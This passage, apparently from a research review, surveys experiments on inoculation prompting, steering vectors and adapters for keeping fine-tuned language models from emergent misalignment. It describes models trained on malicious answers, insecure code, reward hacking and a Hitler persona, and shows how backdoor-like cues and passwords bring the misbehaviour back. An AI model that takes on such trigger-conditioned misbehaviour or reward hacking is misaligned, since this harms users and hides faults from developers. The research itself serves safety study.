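The researchers compared this method with inoculation prompts and other techniques in nine setups covering several model families. In one, they trained a model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. Averaged over all nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompts did. Two variants that could turn the adapter down during training preserved more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less.

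As a group, the adapters offered the best observed combinations of suppression and retention, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how large their advantage was or whether it would hold elsewhere. The comparison favored the prompts in one respect, because in the four set-ups that involved emergent misalignment, Riché and colleagues reported whichever of three prompts had worked best but used the first adapter they trained.

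The adapters' advantage was clearer for three behaviors that prompts could not reliably elicit. In the first set-up, Llama 3.1 70B was trained on 50,000 French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher. Before training, the model could not use the cipher even when given the rules, and an inoculation prompt did not keep it from learning the cipher. When trained with an adapter that already produced the cipher, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French. In the second, the model refused to produce hate speech when the prompt demanded it, and the adapters kept it from learning the behavior in training while the prompt did not. The third behavior was flattery in a base model that followed instructions poorly, and there the adapters partly prevented the learning while the prompt did not prevent it at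 all.

Two control experiments show that the content of the adapter matters. A random adapter of the same size made no difference. An adapter for an unrelated trait weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait somewhat, but suppressed the unwanted one much less than the matching adapter did. In most setups, the matching adapter also lowered the loss at the start of training, as the less-to-learn view predicts.

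These results are the main argument against the explaining-away view. An adapter makes bad answers more likely without ordering the model to give them, permitting them or explaining why they are acceptable in training. A model can therefore be protected without a verbal excuse, and in these experiments the protection was often better without one.

The argument is strongest against the version in which the assistant in effect reasons "I was told to". It is weaker against the persona selection model, because an adapter trained on bad behavior may temporarily turn the Assistant into a bad character, so that later training does little to push it further in that direction. The success of adapters also doesn't prove that prompts work the same way, since a prompt may both lower the error and change what the training answers imply about the assistant.

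### Steering compared with prompting

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, falls between an adapter and a prompt. Researchers have a model answer questions both as an evil assistant and as an ordinary one, then subtract its average hidden state in the ordinary answers from its average in the evil ones. The difference is a vector associated with evil, which they add to the model's hidden states during training and remove afterward. The groups behind inoculation prompting suggested in their joint announcement that steering could be seen as a variant of their technique.

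Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting the Gradient* that steering and inoculation protect in different ways. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 malicious answers, and a language model graded the results for evil from 0 to 100. Without protection, the trained model scored 91.7. Steering reduced the score to 33.3, and inoculation reduced it to 31.6 when each example carried one of three prompts, such as a request to show malice and focus on harming people.

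They then measured which way training was pulling the model. For each hidden state *h*, an algorithm can calculate the change that would reduce the loss fastest. Grant and colleagues compared this change with the evil direction *v*:

*C̄* = the average over tokens of cos( −∇ₕ*L*, *v* ),

where *L* is the loss and tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A positive value means that training pulls the model toward evil, and a negative value means that it pulls the model away. The table gives this pull and the average loss per token before any fine-tuning.

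| Added to the training examples | Pull along the evil direction | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.0122 | 3.70 |
| Steering vector | −0.0214 | 3.97 |
| Prompts that ask for evil | +0.0023 | 3.36 |
| Neutral prompts | +0.0145 | 3.83 |

Instructing the model to be evil lowered the loss and almost eliminated the pull, as the less-to-learn view predicts, while neutral prompts did neither. The loss fell by only 9%, but much of the loss comes from the exact wording of an answer, which an instruction to be evil doesn't help the model predict. Measuring the loss on only the words that express malice would be more informative, but Grant and colleagues leave that to later work.

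The steering vector raised the loss and still protected the model, so protection doesn't require a smaller error. At this strength, the vector supplies more of the evil direction than the training answers require, so training pushes the model away from that direction. This resembles the instruction that elicited flattery at 95 when the data was at 90. With both methods, training pushes less toward the trait, either because little error remains or because the error now points the other way.

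This difference matters most when a model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be evil and then continued training it on the same data. Strong steering lowered its score by 88.4 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation prompts lowered it by at most 1.6. In a milder case, a model that began at 34.3 ended at 30.3 after further unprotected training and at an average of 25.5 under single prompts. Inoculation prompts can therefore reduce an existing trait, but only modestly. The equation from Wichers and colleagues explains why the prompts did so little in the first case. A model that already matches the bad data has almost no error left for a prompt to remove. For training to push the trait down, the prompt would have to make the model show the trait more strongly than the data does.

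### What remains unexplained about the prompts

Grant and colleagues also altered the pull along the evil direction during one round of training, to test whether it causes a model to learn the trait. Forcing the pull to point away from evil reduced the score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it toward evil while training on harmless answers raised the score from 0 to 97.7, though the model's answers became much less coherent in such experiments. So the direction of the pull can determine whether a model becomes evil.

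Inoculation prompts do not seem to depend on this pull, however. When Grant and colleagues removed it from the training signal altogether, unprotected training still produced a score of 89.6. Training under an inoculation prompt produced 1.1, compared with 1.2 when they left the pull in. The prompt must therefore protect the model by changing the signal in other ways, though Grant and colleagues say that neither method has been fully explained.

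Their behavioral results also count against a simple version of the less-to-learn view. When they rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and trained a model under a single prompt that asked for evil, the model learned only 2% as much capitalization as it did without the prompt. In another run, a prompt that asked only for capitals left just 18% of the evil score. Neither prompt obviously makes the other habit more likely. The separation improved with a training procedure modeled on Tan and colleagues' work, but the evil prompt still left only 39% of the capitalization.

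The number of prompts also mattered. Training with one prompt reduced the evil score to 1.7, but with ten different prompts spread across the examples, the score was 75.7. If all ten elicit evil about equally well, they should lower the error as much as one does. Some may be weaker, but the results also suggest that a model can tie what it learns to a fixed line of text. Consistent with this, changing the system prompt used in testing removed most of the evil that remained after training with three prompts, but lowered the unprotected model's score by only 6.7 points.

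Grant and colleagues also tested prompts unrelated to evil. Neutral instructions and random facts left at least 92% of the evil score, so adding text was not enough by itself to protect the model. Among prompts that asked for flattery, one left 55% of the evil score and another left 92%.

### Where the two views disagree

Both views predict that a stronger instruction protects better, so the correlations in Wichers and colleagues' experiments cannot decide between them.

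The two views differ on whether the instruction has to be true, whether the model has to believe it, and whether its moral meaning matters. On the less-to-learn view, these affect protection only if they change the probability of the training answers. For example, one instruction to cheat on a test might explain that the test is broken, while another might call the model a fraud. If both make the cheating answers equally probable, the less-to-learn view predicts that they will protect equally well. The explaining-away view predicts that the first will protect better because it gives a decent assistant a reason to cheat. Researchers could use Bergen and colleagues' measure to match the two instructions before training. They could also give a model beliefs about the situation in advance and leave the training prompts unchanged.

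The exceptions in the arithmetic task come close to such a test, because instructions that elicited similar amounts of agreement differed greatly in how well they protected the model. But the exceptions don't clearly favor the explaining-away view, since "Behave as if" and "Respond as if" give an assistant much the same excuse. The difference in protection may instead come from how probable each phrase made the exact wording of the training answers, but the researchers did not report those probabilities.

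### How training could assign the cause

In online discussions, some alignment researchers have argued that the attribution happens through gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. When a model learns to cheat under an instruction to cheat, gradient descent can strengthen the link between the instruction and cheating without making the model worse in general. The model doesn't need to reason about why it is cheating, and an adapter can take the place of the instruction.

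A simple example shows how this could work. Let the log odds of a bad answer be *b* + *wc*, where *b* is the model's general tendency, *w* is the influence of the instruction, and *c* is 1 when the instruction is present and 0 otherwise. Both *b* and *w* contribute to every training answer, so gradient descent changes them equally. In the earlier example, the log odds had to rise by 3.21 under the instruction. Here, *b* and *w* each rise by half of that, and only the rise in *b* remains when the instruction is gone. The probability of a bad answer on ordinary prompts ends at 9%, compared with 34% when the whole rise carried over.

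If this happens in real models, training should make them more responsive to the instruction. Wichers and colleagues found mixed evidence. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation increased the unwanted behavior when the prompt asked for it. Most of the others showed no significant difference, and the model trained on Reddit posts became less abusive when told to be mean. Riché and colleagues tested their adapters only in supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning could give different results.

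The example also implies that an irrelevant line would receive half of the change if it appeared in every training example, even if it had no influence at first. The bad answer would then end at 59% on ordinary prompts instead of 99%. The evidence only partly supports this. Grant and colleagues found that neutral prompts and random facts gave almost no protection, but Riché and Warncke found irrelevant prompts that did suppress what a model had learned.

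## Third view: the behavior is learned and tied to the prompt

In the third view, the model learns the unwanted behavior despite the instruction, but produces it mainly when the prompt resembles the training prompt. Ordinary test questions don't resemble it, so the model looks almost unchanged. This is a problem for developers because users of a released model write prompts that nobody has tested, and some may bring the behavior back.

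In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke call a trait conditionalized on a pattern if the fine-tuned model shows the trait much more strongly when the prompt contains that pattern than across a varied set of prompts that lack it. The pattern can be a sentence, a format or even the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, and it need not be related to the trait.

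### How a fixed line becomes a cue

The earlier example of gradient descent shows how this could happen. There, training split its effect equally between the model's general tendency and the influence of a line that appeared in every example. Suppose that developers instead use *n* different wordings, each in an equal share of the examples. Every example still changes the general tendency, but only one in *n* changes the influence of any particular wording. If the log odds of an answer have to rise by *R* under the training prompts, the general tendency rises by

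*R* × *n* / (*n* + 1).

This is the part that remains on ordinary prompts, and it makes up half of the rise with one wording, 91% with ten and 99.9% with a thousand.

Suppose the training data teaches a model two behaviors, one wanted and one unwanted. The model shows each behavior 2% of the time before training and 99% of the time under the training prompts by the end. Before training, the instruction raises the rate of the unwanted behavior to 80%, however the instruction is worded, and has no effect on the wanted one.

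| Training prompts | Wanted habit on ordinary prompts | Unwanted habit on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 99% | 99% |
| One fixed wording | 59% | 9% |
| Ten wordings | 98% | 27% |
| A thousand wordings | 99% | 33% |

A fixed line weakens both habits, including the wanted one, which it doesn't mention. Varying the wording restores the wanted habit and some of the unwanted one, which still stays far below 99% because the instruction left the model less of it to learn. The second and third views can therefore both be true of the same model, and comparing one wording with many is a way to tell them apart. But the example assumes that the model responds to exact wordings. If it tied the habit to the meaning the wordings share, varying them would not restore the habit.

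### Real and fake inoculation

In online discussions, alignment researchers call inoculation "real" if the instruction's meaning changes what the model learns from the bad answers. They call it "fake" if the instruction works as a backdoor trigger, a cue that switches the model into a separate mode of behavior regardless of the instruction's meaning.

| Test | Real inoculation | Fake inoculation |
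|---|---|---|
| Train under a random string | No protection | About as much protection |
| Train under a request not to misbehave | No protection | About as much protection |
| Look for useful skills from the same data, without the line | The model has them | The model mostly lacks them |

One informal experiment from these discussions fits the fake kind. A model trained on malicious answers under an instruction was not broadly misaligned when the instruction was removed, but with the instruction restored, it was more misaligned than a model trained on the same answers with no instruction. A random string worked about as well as the instruction. The suggested explanation is that the model had split into two modes, and the mode triggered by the instruction or string had been trained only on malicious answers.

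Fake inoculation can't explain everything. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, even though they had lost most of their broader misalignment. If both behaviors had only been tied to the prompt, removing the instruction should have hidden both. One participant in the discussion guessed that real and fake inoculation contribute about equally in such cases, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

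### Irrelevant lines and thousands of rewordings

Riché and Warncke came closest to doing so. They repeated seven experiments from the two original inoculation projects and added two comparisons. In one, every training example began with a fixed line unrelated to the data, such as a fact about Venus or the persona of a perfume designer. In the other, they replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rewordings of it, usually several thousand.

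| Training data | Effect of irrelevant lines | Effect of rewording the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that combine two styles, such as French and playful | Some suppressed one or both styles | Restored most of the wanted style and a little of the unwanted one |
| Math answers in Spanish capitals | No suppression, and both habits spread more widely | Restored the wanted habit and some of the unwanted one |
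| Bad medical advice | One partly suppressed emergent misalignment | Restored most of the narrow habit and left little protection |
| Insecure code | One clearly suppressed emergent misalignment | Removed the protection |
| Reward hacking | Moderate suppression | Removed most of the protection |
| Python solutions that cheat on tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Abusive replies to Reddit posts | Moderate suppression of abuse | Inconclusive |

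The third view predicts that irrelevant lines can suppress a trait, but not that they would suppress it in one data set and have the opposite effect in another. Riché and Warncke found no rule for when this happens. Suppression grew with the amount of training data in the styles experiment but showed no clear trend in the Spanish one.

An even smaller prompt change reduced emergent misalignment in the insecure-code experiment. Qwen's default system prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant. A model trained under this prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant." showed significantly less emergent misalignment than when both prompts were the same, though neither prompt asks for or excuses bad behavior. Any study that adds a line during training and removes it for the test also creates such a mismatch, so part of the benefit it measures may come from the mismatch rather than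 from inoculation. A fairer comparison would also add an irrelevant line when training the uninoculated model.

Riché and Warncke also point out a problem unrelated to cues. Some inoculation prompts ask for exactly what the data teaches. If developers want a model to keep a narrow habit without becoming broadly misaligned, a prompt that requests the habit leaves the model little to learn, including the habit itself. In the insecure-code experiment, only a prompt of this kind protected the model, while one that described general misalignment did not. The first prompt may have worked by keeping training from having much effect.

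Rewording the instruction does not cleanly measure how much of the protection depends on a cue. Riché and Warncke suspect that real inoculation itself begins with conditionalization. On their account, the model quickly ties the unwanted trait to the instruction more strongly than it ties the wanted one, and training then puts little pressure on it to learn a general version of the unwanted trait. Constant rewording could slow the conditionalization. If protection disappears under rewording, it may have been fake, or the rewording may have kept real inoculation from starting.

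They therefore don't estimate how much of inoculation's effect conditionalization explains, and say only that the share depends strongly on the setup. They still believe that genuine inoculation is mainly responsible when the method works well. Their experiments can't settle this, because they used fairly weak models and one training run per condition. They also had trouble reproducing two of the seven experiments. In the Reddit experiment, for example, the untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness, compared with about 0.08 in the original work.

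### Misalignment that returns with a cue

If a behavior is tied to the training prompt, similar prompts should bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on several kinds of data, starting with models trained to write insecure code in response to requests that gave an educational purpose. These models had been important evidence for the first view because they did not seem to become broadly misaligned. Seven GPT-4.1 models trained this way again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note, so the note alone does not cause misalignment. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

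The team then trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code while instructing them to be malicious and evil. Some harmless system prompts, including ones that asked for honesty or truth-seeking, made these models give misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar control. Before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, its misalignment rate was 0.00 with or without cues resembling the training prompt. After fine-tuning, the cues raised the rate from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51. In both studies, the prompts or cues must have brought out something the models learned in fine-tuning.

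One training data set mixes 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, with 3,000 ordinary ones. All 90 questions request the same unusual answer format. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data behave normally until a question requests that format, and then they give their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of them, the persona largely disappeared when the instruction was removed, even if the question requested the format. With the instruction restored, these nine gave the name almost every time.

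Other prompts also brought back the persona, including one that told the model never to adopt an unexpected character and some that shared only a few words with the instruction. The results varied greatly between training runs. Under one prompt, some models never gave the name, while others gave it 90% of the time. That prompt also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without the instruction, so its effect was not entirely due to inoculation. A second instruction, which asked for answers that a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, worked much better. It removed the persona in every run, and only close paraphrases of the instruction brought the persona back.

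The behavior's return under the opposite instruction is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has attributed its behavior to an outside cause. Someone who played a villain because the script required it has no reason to play one when told not to. The result makes more sense if the model responds to how close a prompt is to the training prompt and the word "never" has little effect. In Kwon and colleagues' work, closeness in the model's hidden states predicted the behavior's return. It did so best in the middle layers for emergent misalignment and near the output for capital letters. A cue for misalignment may therefore work through something more abstract than the words it shares with the training prompt.

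### When the model writes its own training answers

In these experiments, someone else had written the training answers. To come closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues also had a model answer under the inoculation prompt and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. In their main test, these were confident false answers to trivia questions. Training a model on exactly what it already produces would teach it almost nothing, so the team first filtered the answers by an arbitrary rule, such as discarding every answer with a word that began with "a".

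The table gives the share of misaligned answers when a cue was present. The cue was the exact training prompt for the trivia data and a note about teaching for the other data.

| Model and training data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
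| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The results in the table mostly point the opposite way from the experiment with flattering interview answers, which suggested that an instruction would protect a model less when the model writes its own answers. Even in the first row, where a good deal of misalignment remained under the exact prompt, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning.

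The less-to-learn view explains this better. A model's own answers are already likely under the instruction, so they leave little error to correct. To test this more closely, the team collected false trivia answers from five models and sorted them into five levels by their probability under the model to be trained. They then trained that model separately on each level. Under the exact training prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rose from 0.2% with the most probable answers to 8.7% at the fourth level, then fell to 7.4% at the fifth, the least probable. Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.7% to 15.8% at the fourth level. Models trained without the instruction showed no similar rise.

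This may also explain Qwen3-32B's poor result in the table. In another trivia test, it did equally badly on its own answers and on GPT-4.1's, at about 12% for both. With a stricter filter, which made GPT-4.1's answers less typical of what Qwen would have written, the figures were 2.3% for its own answers and 11.5% for GPT-4.1's. The results seem to depend on how unexpected the answers are, and authorship is only a rough guide to that. The second view then helps explain the third, because the model learns whatever the instruction leaves unlearned while the instruction is present as a cue.

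Models in reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's false answers, with and without Qwen's reasoning. Misalignment under the exact prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. The team also compares both figures with the 18.4% in the table, but the answers behind that figure had passed through a different filter and were much shorter. The team suggests that the reasoning extends the inoculation by stating a harmless motive, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. This would support the first view. But DeepSeek's reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B, which gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time.

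### How much the cues take back

A cue usually brings back only part of what inoculation has removed. When the prompt included the note about teaching, GPT-4.1 models trained on another model's insecure code gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time if the training requests had stated an educational purpose, and 64.1% if they had not. For bad security advice, the figures were 11.6% and 67.8%. The Hitler persona is the main exception, because training with the roleplaying instruction made that instruction a new and very reliable trigger. When it was restored, inoculated models gave the name almost every time, while models trained without the instruction never gave it under the same prompt.

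Some cues have little effect. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) closely repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B and found only three misaligned answers among 721 under the harmless variant of the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues had also found a low rate for that model. The newer result comes from a single training run and eight test questions, so it is weak evidence about other models or cues.

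*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tests the third view more directly by comparing inoculation prompts with placebo prompts. Instructions that elicited the unwanted trait reduced emergent misalignment more than the placebos did, so the protection depends on the prompt's content and not only on the presence of a fixed line. Strong instructions lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Some of the protection also remained when the instruction was present in the test. If the instruction were only a switch, restoring it would have turned the behavior fully back on. In these experiments, conditionalization can therefore be only part of the explanation.

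The experiments are also small. Dubiński and colleagues call their setting a toy and did not test reinforcement learning. They note that Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and they offer several reasons why it worked so well. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, and the tests did not include the training instruction. Reward hacking may also be less closely associated with evil than a Nazi persona is. The team supports this last idea by ranking its own results, but the ranking is weak evidence because it mixes how often a model calls itself Hitler with how often it gives misaligned answers.

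Developers can also influence which cues a model learns. Dymkiewicz and colleagues started with data in which 5% of the examples showed only the wanted trait. They repeated these clean examples to make up a quarter of the training data and gave them varied, ordinary prompts, while the other examples kept the inoculation prompt. In all six setups, when prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, it appeared less often than after standard inoculation, even with kinds of prompts that were absent from training. Standard inoculation never shows the model good behavior after an ordinary prompt, so the training data doesn't indicate when the model should not behave badly.

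In a further experiment, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained a model to give bad answers when the instruction came with a meaningless password and good ones when the password was wrong or missing. A model trained this way on harmful financial advice gave misaligned answers 76.8% of the time under the instruction with the password and 13.6% without it. So a meaningless cue can largely control broad misalignment, although here the researchers taught the distinction deliberately, and some misalignment still appeared without the password.

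Adapters avoid the problem because if a model ties a trait to an adapter, discarding the adapter removes the cue, and no user can restore it with a prompt. Riché and colleagues compared the two methods in three setups where inoculation prompts were known to leave unexpected cues. After training with inoculation prompts, the trait returned under system prompts that negated the instruction, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or referred to the subject of the data. After training with the basic adapter, none of these system prompts brought it back. An automated search also found no cues beyond those already present in the original model, which the researchers consider weak evidence that none exist.

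### Renewal in animals and people

A learned response can disappear in one setting and return in another. In 1979, Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. They then moved the rats to a different chamber and played the tone without the shock until the fear faded. When the rats heard the tone in the first chamber again, the fear returned. Bouton called this renewal. He argued that the second phase had taught the rats something new about the tone without erasing the fear, and that this new learning depended on where they were. People show a similar effect. In 2002, Jayson Mystkowski and colleagues treated students for a fear of spiders. A week later, more of the fear had returned in the students they tested in a new setting.

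The closest match in fine-tuning is an experiment without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the prompt resembled the coding data, 0.41% of all answers were misaligned. As with the rats, the later training had changed behavior more in one setting than in the other.

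Another of Bouton's findings may apply to inoculation, even though inoculation has no second phase in which the behavior fades. Animals tend to apply the first thing they learn about a signal in new places, while what they learn second depends more on where they learned it. A chat model has usually learned to behave decently in many kinds of conversations before it is trained on bad answers with one fixed line in the prompt. If models learn similarly, the bad behavior should depend on that line more than the good behavior depends on any particular prompt.

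The rats' behavior can be explained without assuming that they judged why they had been afraid. So when a behavior returns with its training prompt, that is poor evidence that the model has attributed the behavior to the instruction, because simple learning about settings predicts the same thing. The two explanations predict different results when a cue resembles the training prompt but gives no reason to misbehave, as the honesty prompts and the opposite instruction do. In those cases, the models behaved more like the rats than like people who had found an outside reason for what they did.

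## Does it matter what the instruction says?

If inoculation works only through a cue, any distinctive line should work, because anything that regularly accompanies a behavior can become a cue for it, as the chamber did for Bouton's rats. The explaining-away and less-to-learn views both require the line to be relevant to the bad answers.

Researchers have tested this by changing the wording of the instruction and what the model has learned about the words. In most results, a relevant instruction protects better than an irrelevant one. Single words and recurring features of the prompt also have effects that meaning doesn't explain.

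### Changing the words

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code with four different prompts. The general prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The specific prompt told the model that its code often contained a subtle error but that it was helpful, honest and harmless outside of code. The placebo was nearly identical to the specific prompt, but replaced the mention of the error with a remark that users often ask for code. The fourth prompt was a meaningless string. The general and specific prompts protected the model against emergent misalignment, and the placebo and the string did not.

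The placebo contains the same promise of good behavior outside of code as the specific line, so the promise alone can't have protected the model. The mention of errors made the difference. This is evidence against the view that the instruction works only as a cue. It doesn't decide between the first two views, because mentioning errors both gives a reason for bad code and makes bad code more likely.

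A second test used a backdoor trigger. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code and added a special string to the user's message in each insecure example. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and good ones otherwise. Adding a line during training that said the assistant was evil only when the string was present made the string largely ineffective. Mentioning "an unusual token" without identifying it also worked, even when the line described the resulting behavior only as unusual. The plain evil line was much less effective here, as was a line about unusual behavior that didn't mention the token.

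All five instructions were fixed lines, so a pure cue account gives no reason for their effects to differ. The less-to-learn view gives one, because the plain evil line makes bad answers likely with or without the string. The model therefore still has to learn that the string matters.

The instruction's meaning explains other results from the same work less well. "You are malicious." brought emergent misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil." had much less effect, although the two explain the bad behavior in nearly the same way. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote lists of random numbers under an instruction to love owls. Another copy, fine-tuned on about 30,000 of the lists, named the owl as its favorite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%, although the training answers were only numbers. Adding a line about loving owls during training prevented this change, and so did a line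 about hating owls, but a line about loving birds did not.

An instruction about hating owls doesn't explain numbers that came from a model that loves them. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to give more weight to the word "owl" itself, and that any instruction containing the word gave it that weight instead. This fits the less-to-learn view if the word makes the same numbers more likely regardless of what the sentence around it means, but it is hard to reconcile with the explaining-away view.

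The instruction's meaning also had a limited effect when the researchers tested their inoculated insecure-code models under new prompts. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" both brought back some misalignment, although the models had seen neither line in training. Both lines refer to the subject of the training data.

### Changing what the words mean

A cleaner test keeps the prompt's wording the same and changes what the model has learned to associate with it. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob.", in capitals when it was "You are Alice." and in ordinary English when it described a helpful assistant. They then fine-tuned the model on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of the two names in the system prompt. Bob's name kept the model from learning Spanish about as well as a prompt that mentioned Spanish directly.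 Alice's name made the model favor Spanish without capitals, as expected, but much less strongly than a prompt that mentioned capitals directly. The average log probability of such answers leveled off at around −5, a probability below 1%.

In another version, the researchers first trained the model to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob, then trained it further on answers that were all in German. The model still spoke Spanish as Bob when those answers came with Alice's name, but it switched to German when they came with "You are a helpful assistant." It also spoke German as Bob when the researchers skipped the first stage and trained the original model under Alice's name. A name therefore worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned which language went with it.

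However, skipping the first stage removed both Alice's link with German and the lesson that a name decides the language. That lesson might by itself help a model keep Alice's habits separate from Bob's. The experiment with capitals partly answers this objection, because both names were part of the same first stage and still shifted later learning in different directions.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a much larger version of this experiment. The researchers added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model as the name of a special mode. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave in that mode and behave well otherwise. After some ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky advice, using system prompts that placed it in the special mode. When tested without the token, the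 model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misaligned answers in other tests 17% of the time. For a model trained with the same system prompts but none of the documents, the rates were 49% and 41%.

The researchers also wrote documents that gave the mode a harmless meaning. In some, the mode made the AI relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, and in others it changed nothing. These documents lowered misalignment by an average of 9 percentage points for risky advice and 13 points in the other tests, while documents about misbehavior lowered it by about 32 and 20 points. So a relevant meaning helped, but just learning about a special mode gave some protection. In reinforcement learning, where the model was rewarded only for dangerous advice, the harmless documents did not protect it.

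After reinforcement learning, prompts that negated the mode or replaced the token with English synonyms often still brought out misaligned behavior. The researchers conclude that the boundary follows the token more than its meaning. The results with negated prompts support this, but the results with synonyms are evidence against it, since a synonym shares the token's meaning but not its form. The model seems to have learned roughly what the mode was about while giving little weight to "not."

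### Six copies of one model

These experiments measure the effect of an instruction's meaning by what models write. In August 2026, a researcher posted a study online that also looked at models' internal activity. It compared the original Qwen2.5-14B with five fine-tuned copies, four trained on the same bad medical advice and one on good advice. The four differed only in the system prompt used during training. The table shows their answers to 41 non-medical questions, with no added system prompt.

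| Training data and system prompt | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad advice, no added prompt | 37.4% |
| Bad advice, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
| Bad advice, three neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% |
| Bad advice, 2,500 rewordings of the evil line | 16.7% |
| Good advice, no added prompt | 4.0% |
| No fine-tuning | 3.7% |

The evil line kept the model at its original level. The facts, which don't explain the bad medical advice, still prevented about two thirds of the increase. The rewordings, which kept the evil line's meaning, did slightly worse than the facts. So using a single fixed sentence seems to have mattered at least as much as using a relevant one. The study also used one evil line but three facts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of meaning.

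The researcher subtracted the original model's average hidden state in one middle layer from the unprotected model's. Earlier work had suggested that the resulting direction carries emergent misalignment. Removing it from the unprotected model's activations cut misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9% and made the answers slightly more coherent. Removing a random direction of the same size cut them only to 21.1%. The direction therefore helps cause the misaligned answers.

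The researcher then tested whether relevant instructions suppressed this direction more than the facts did, after adjusting for differences in behavior and answer length. On a scale where 0 is the unprotected model and 1 is the original, the estimated effect of meaning was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.052 to 0.039). Larger sets of questions gave similar results.

This is evidence against a special internal effect of the instruction's meaning, but not against the explaining-away view as a whole. If a relevant instruction keeps misalignment from forming, it should reduce the bad behavior and the internal direction together, so an analysis that holds behavior constant removes much of the effect it is meant to measure.

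Without their training prompts, all three protected models lay further from the unprotected model along the internal direction than the model trained on good advice did. With the prompts restored, each moved to about halfway between the unprotected model and the good-advice model, even after the researcher subtracted the shift that the same prompt caused in a reference model. The bad medical advice also returned. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched it, the model trained under the evil line rose from 0.05 to 0.79, and the one trained under facts rose from 0.47 to 0.77, the same score as the unprotected model. An untrained model told to be evil might also give bad medical advice, so the rise under a harmless fact is stronger evidence that the model had learned to give it.

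For broader misalignment, the researcher made that comparison directly, using the eight standard questions.

| Fine-tuned model | Test prompt | Fine-tuned model misaligned | Original model misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained under the evil line | The same line | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Trained under the evil line | A line with the opposite meaning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained under the facts | A fact from training | 22.6% | 0.2% |
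| Trained under the facts | "Iceland has many mosquitoes everywhere." | 22.9% | 0.0% |

The rise to 36.8% in the first row is not evidence that inoculation left hidden misalignment that appears when the model is told to be evil, because the original model (last column) misbehaves just as often under that instruction. The internal measurement still leaves open the possibility of hidden misalignment.

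The facts did create a new trigger. Four other facts of the same length, on subjects absent from the training prompts, raised misalignment to between 17% and 24%, and a much longer one raised it to 24.5%. The original model gave no misaligned answers under any of them. The instruction "Respond using complete sentences only." left the rate at 0.3%. The model may have tied its behavior to factual statements in general, though one instruction is weak evidence. If so, an irrelevant line is risky for developers, because real system prompts often contain facts such as the date or a product description.

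The study used one model, one data set and one type of adapter. The researcher planned the analysis of meaning and the comparison with the original model in advance, but added the internal measurements with restored prompts and the tests of new facts after seeing data. The internal direction also reflects more than misalignment. Along it, the model trained on good medical advice lay 61% of the way from the original to the unprotected model, although its behavior was normal. The researcher also tried to add the direction back to see how easily each model turned bad, but this failed because the answers stopped making sense first.

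### Playing a part and changing what counts as true

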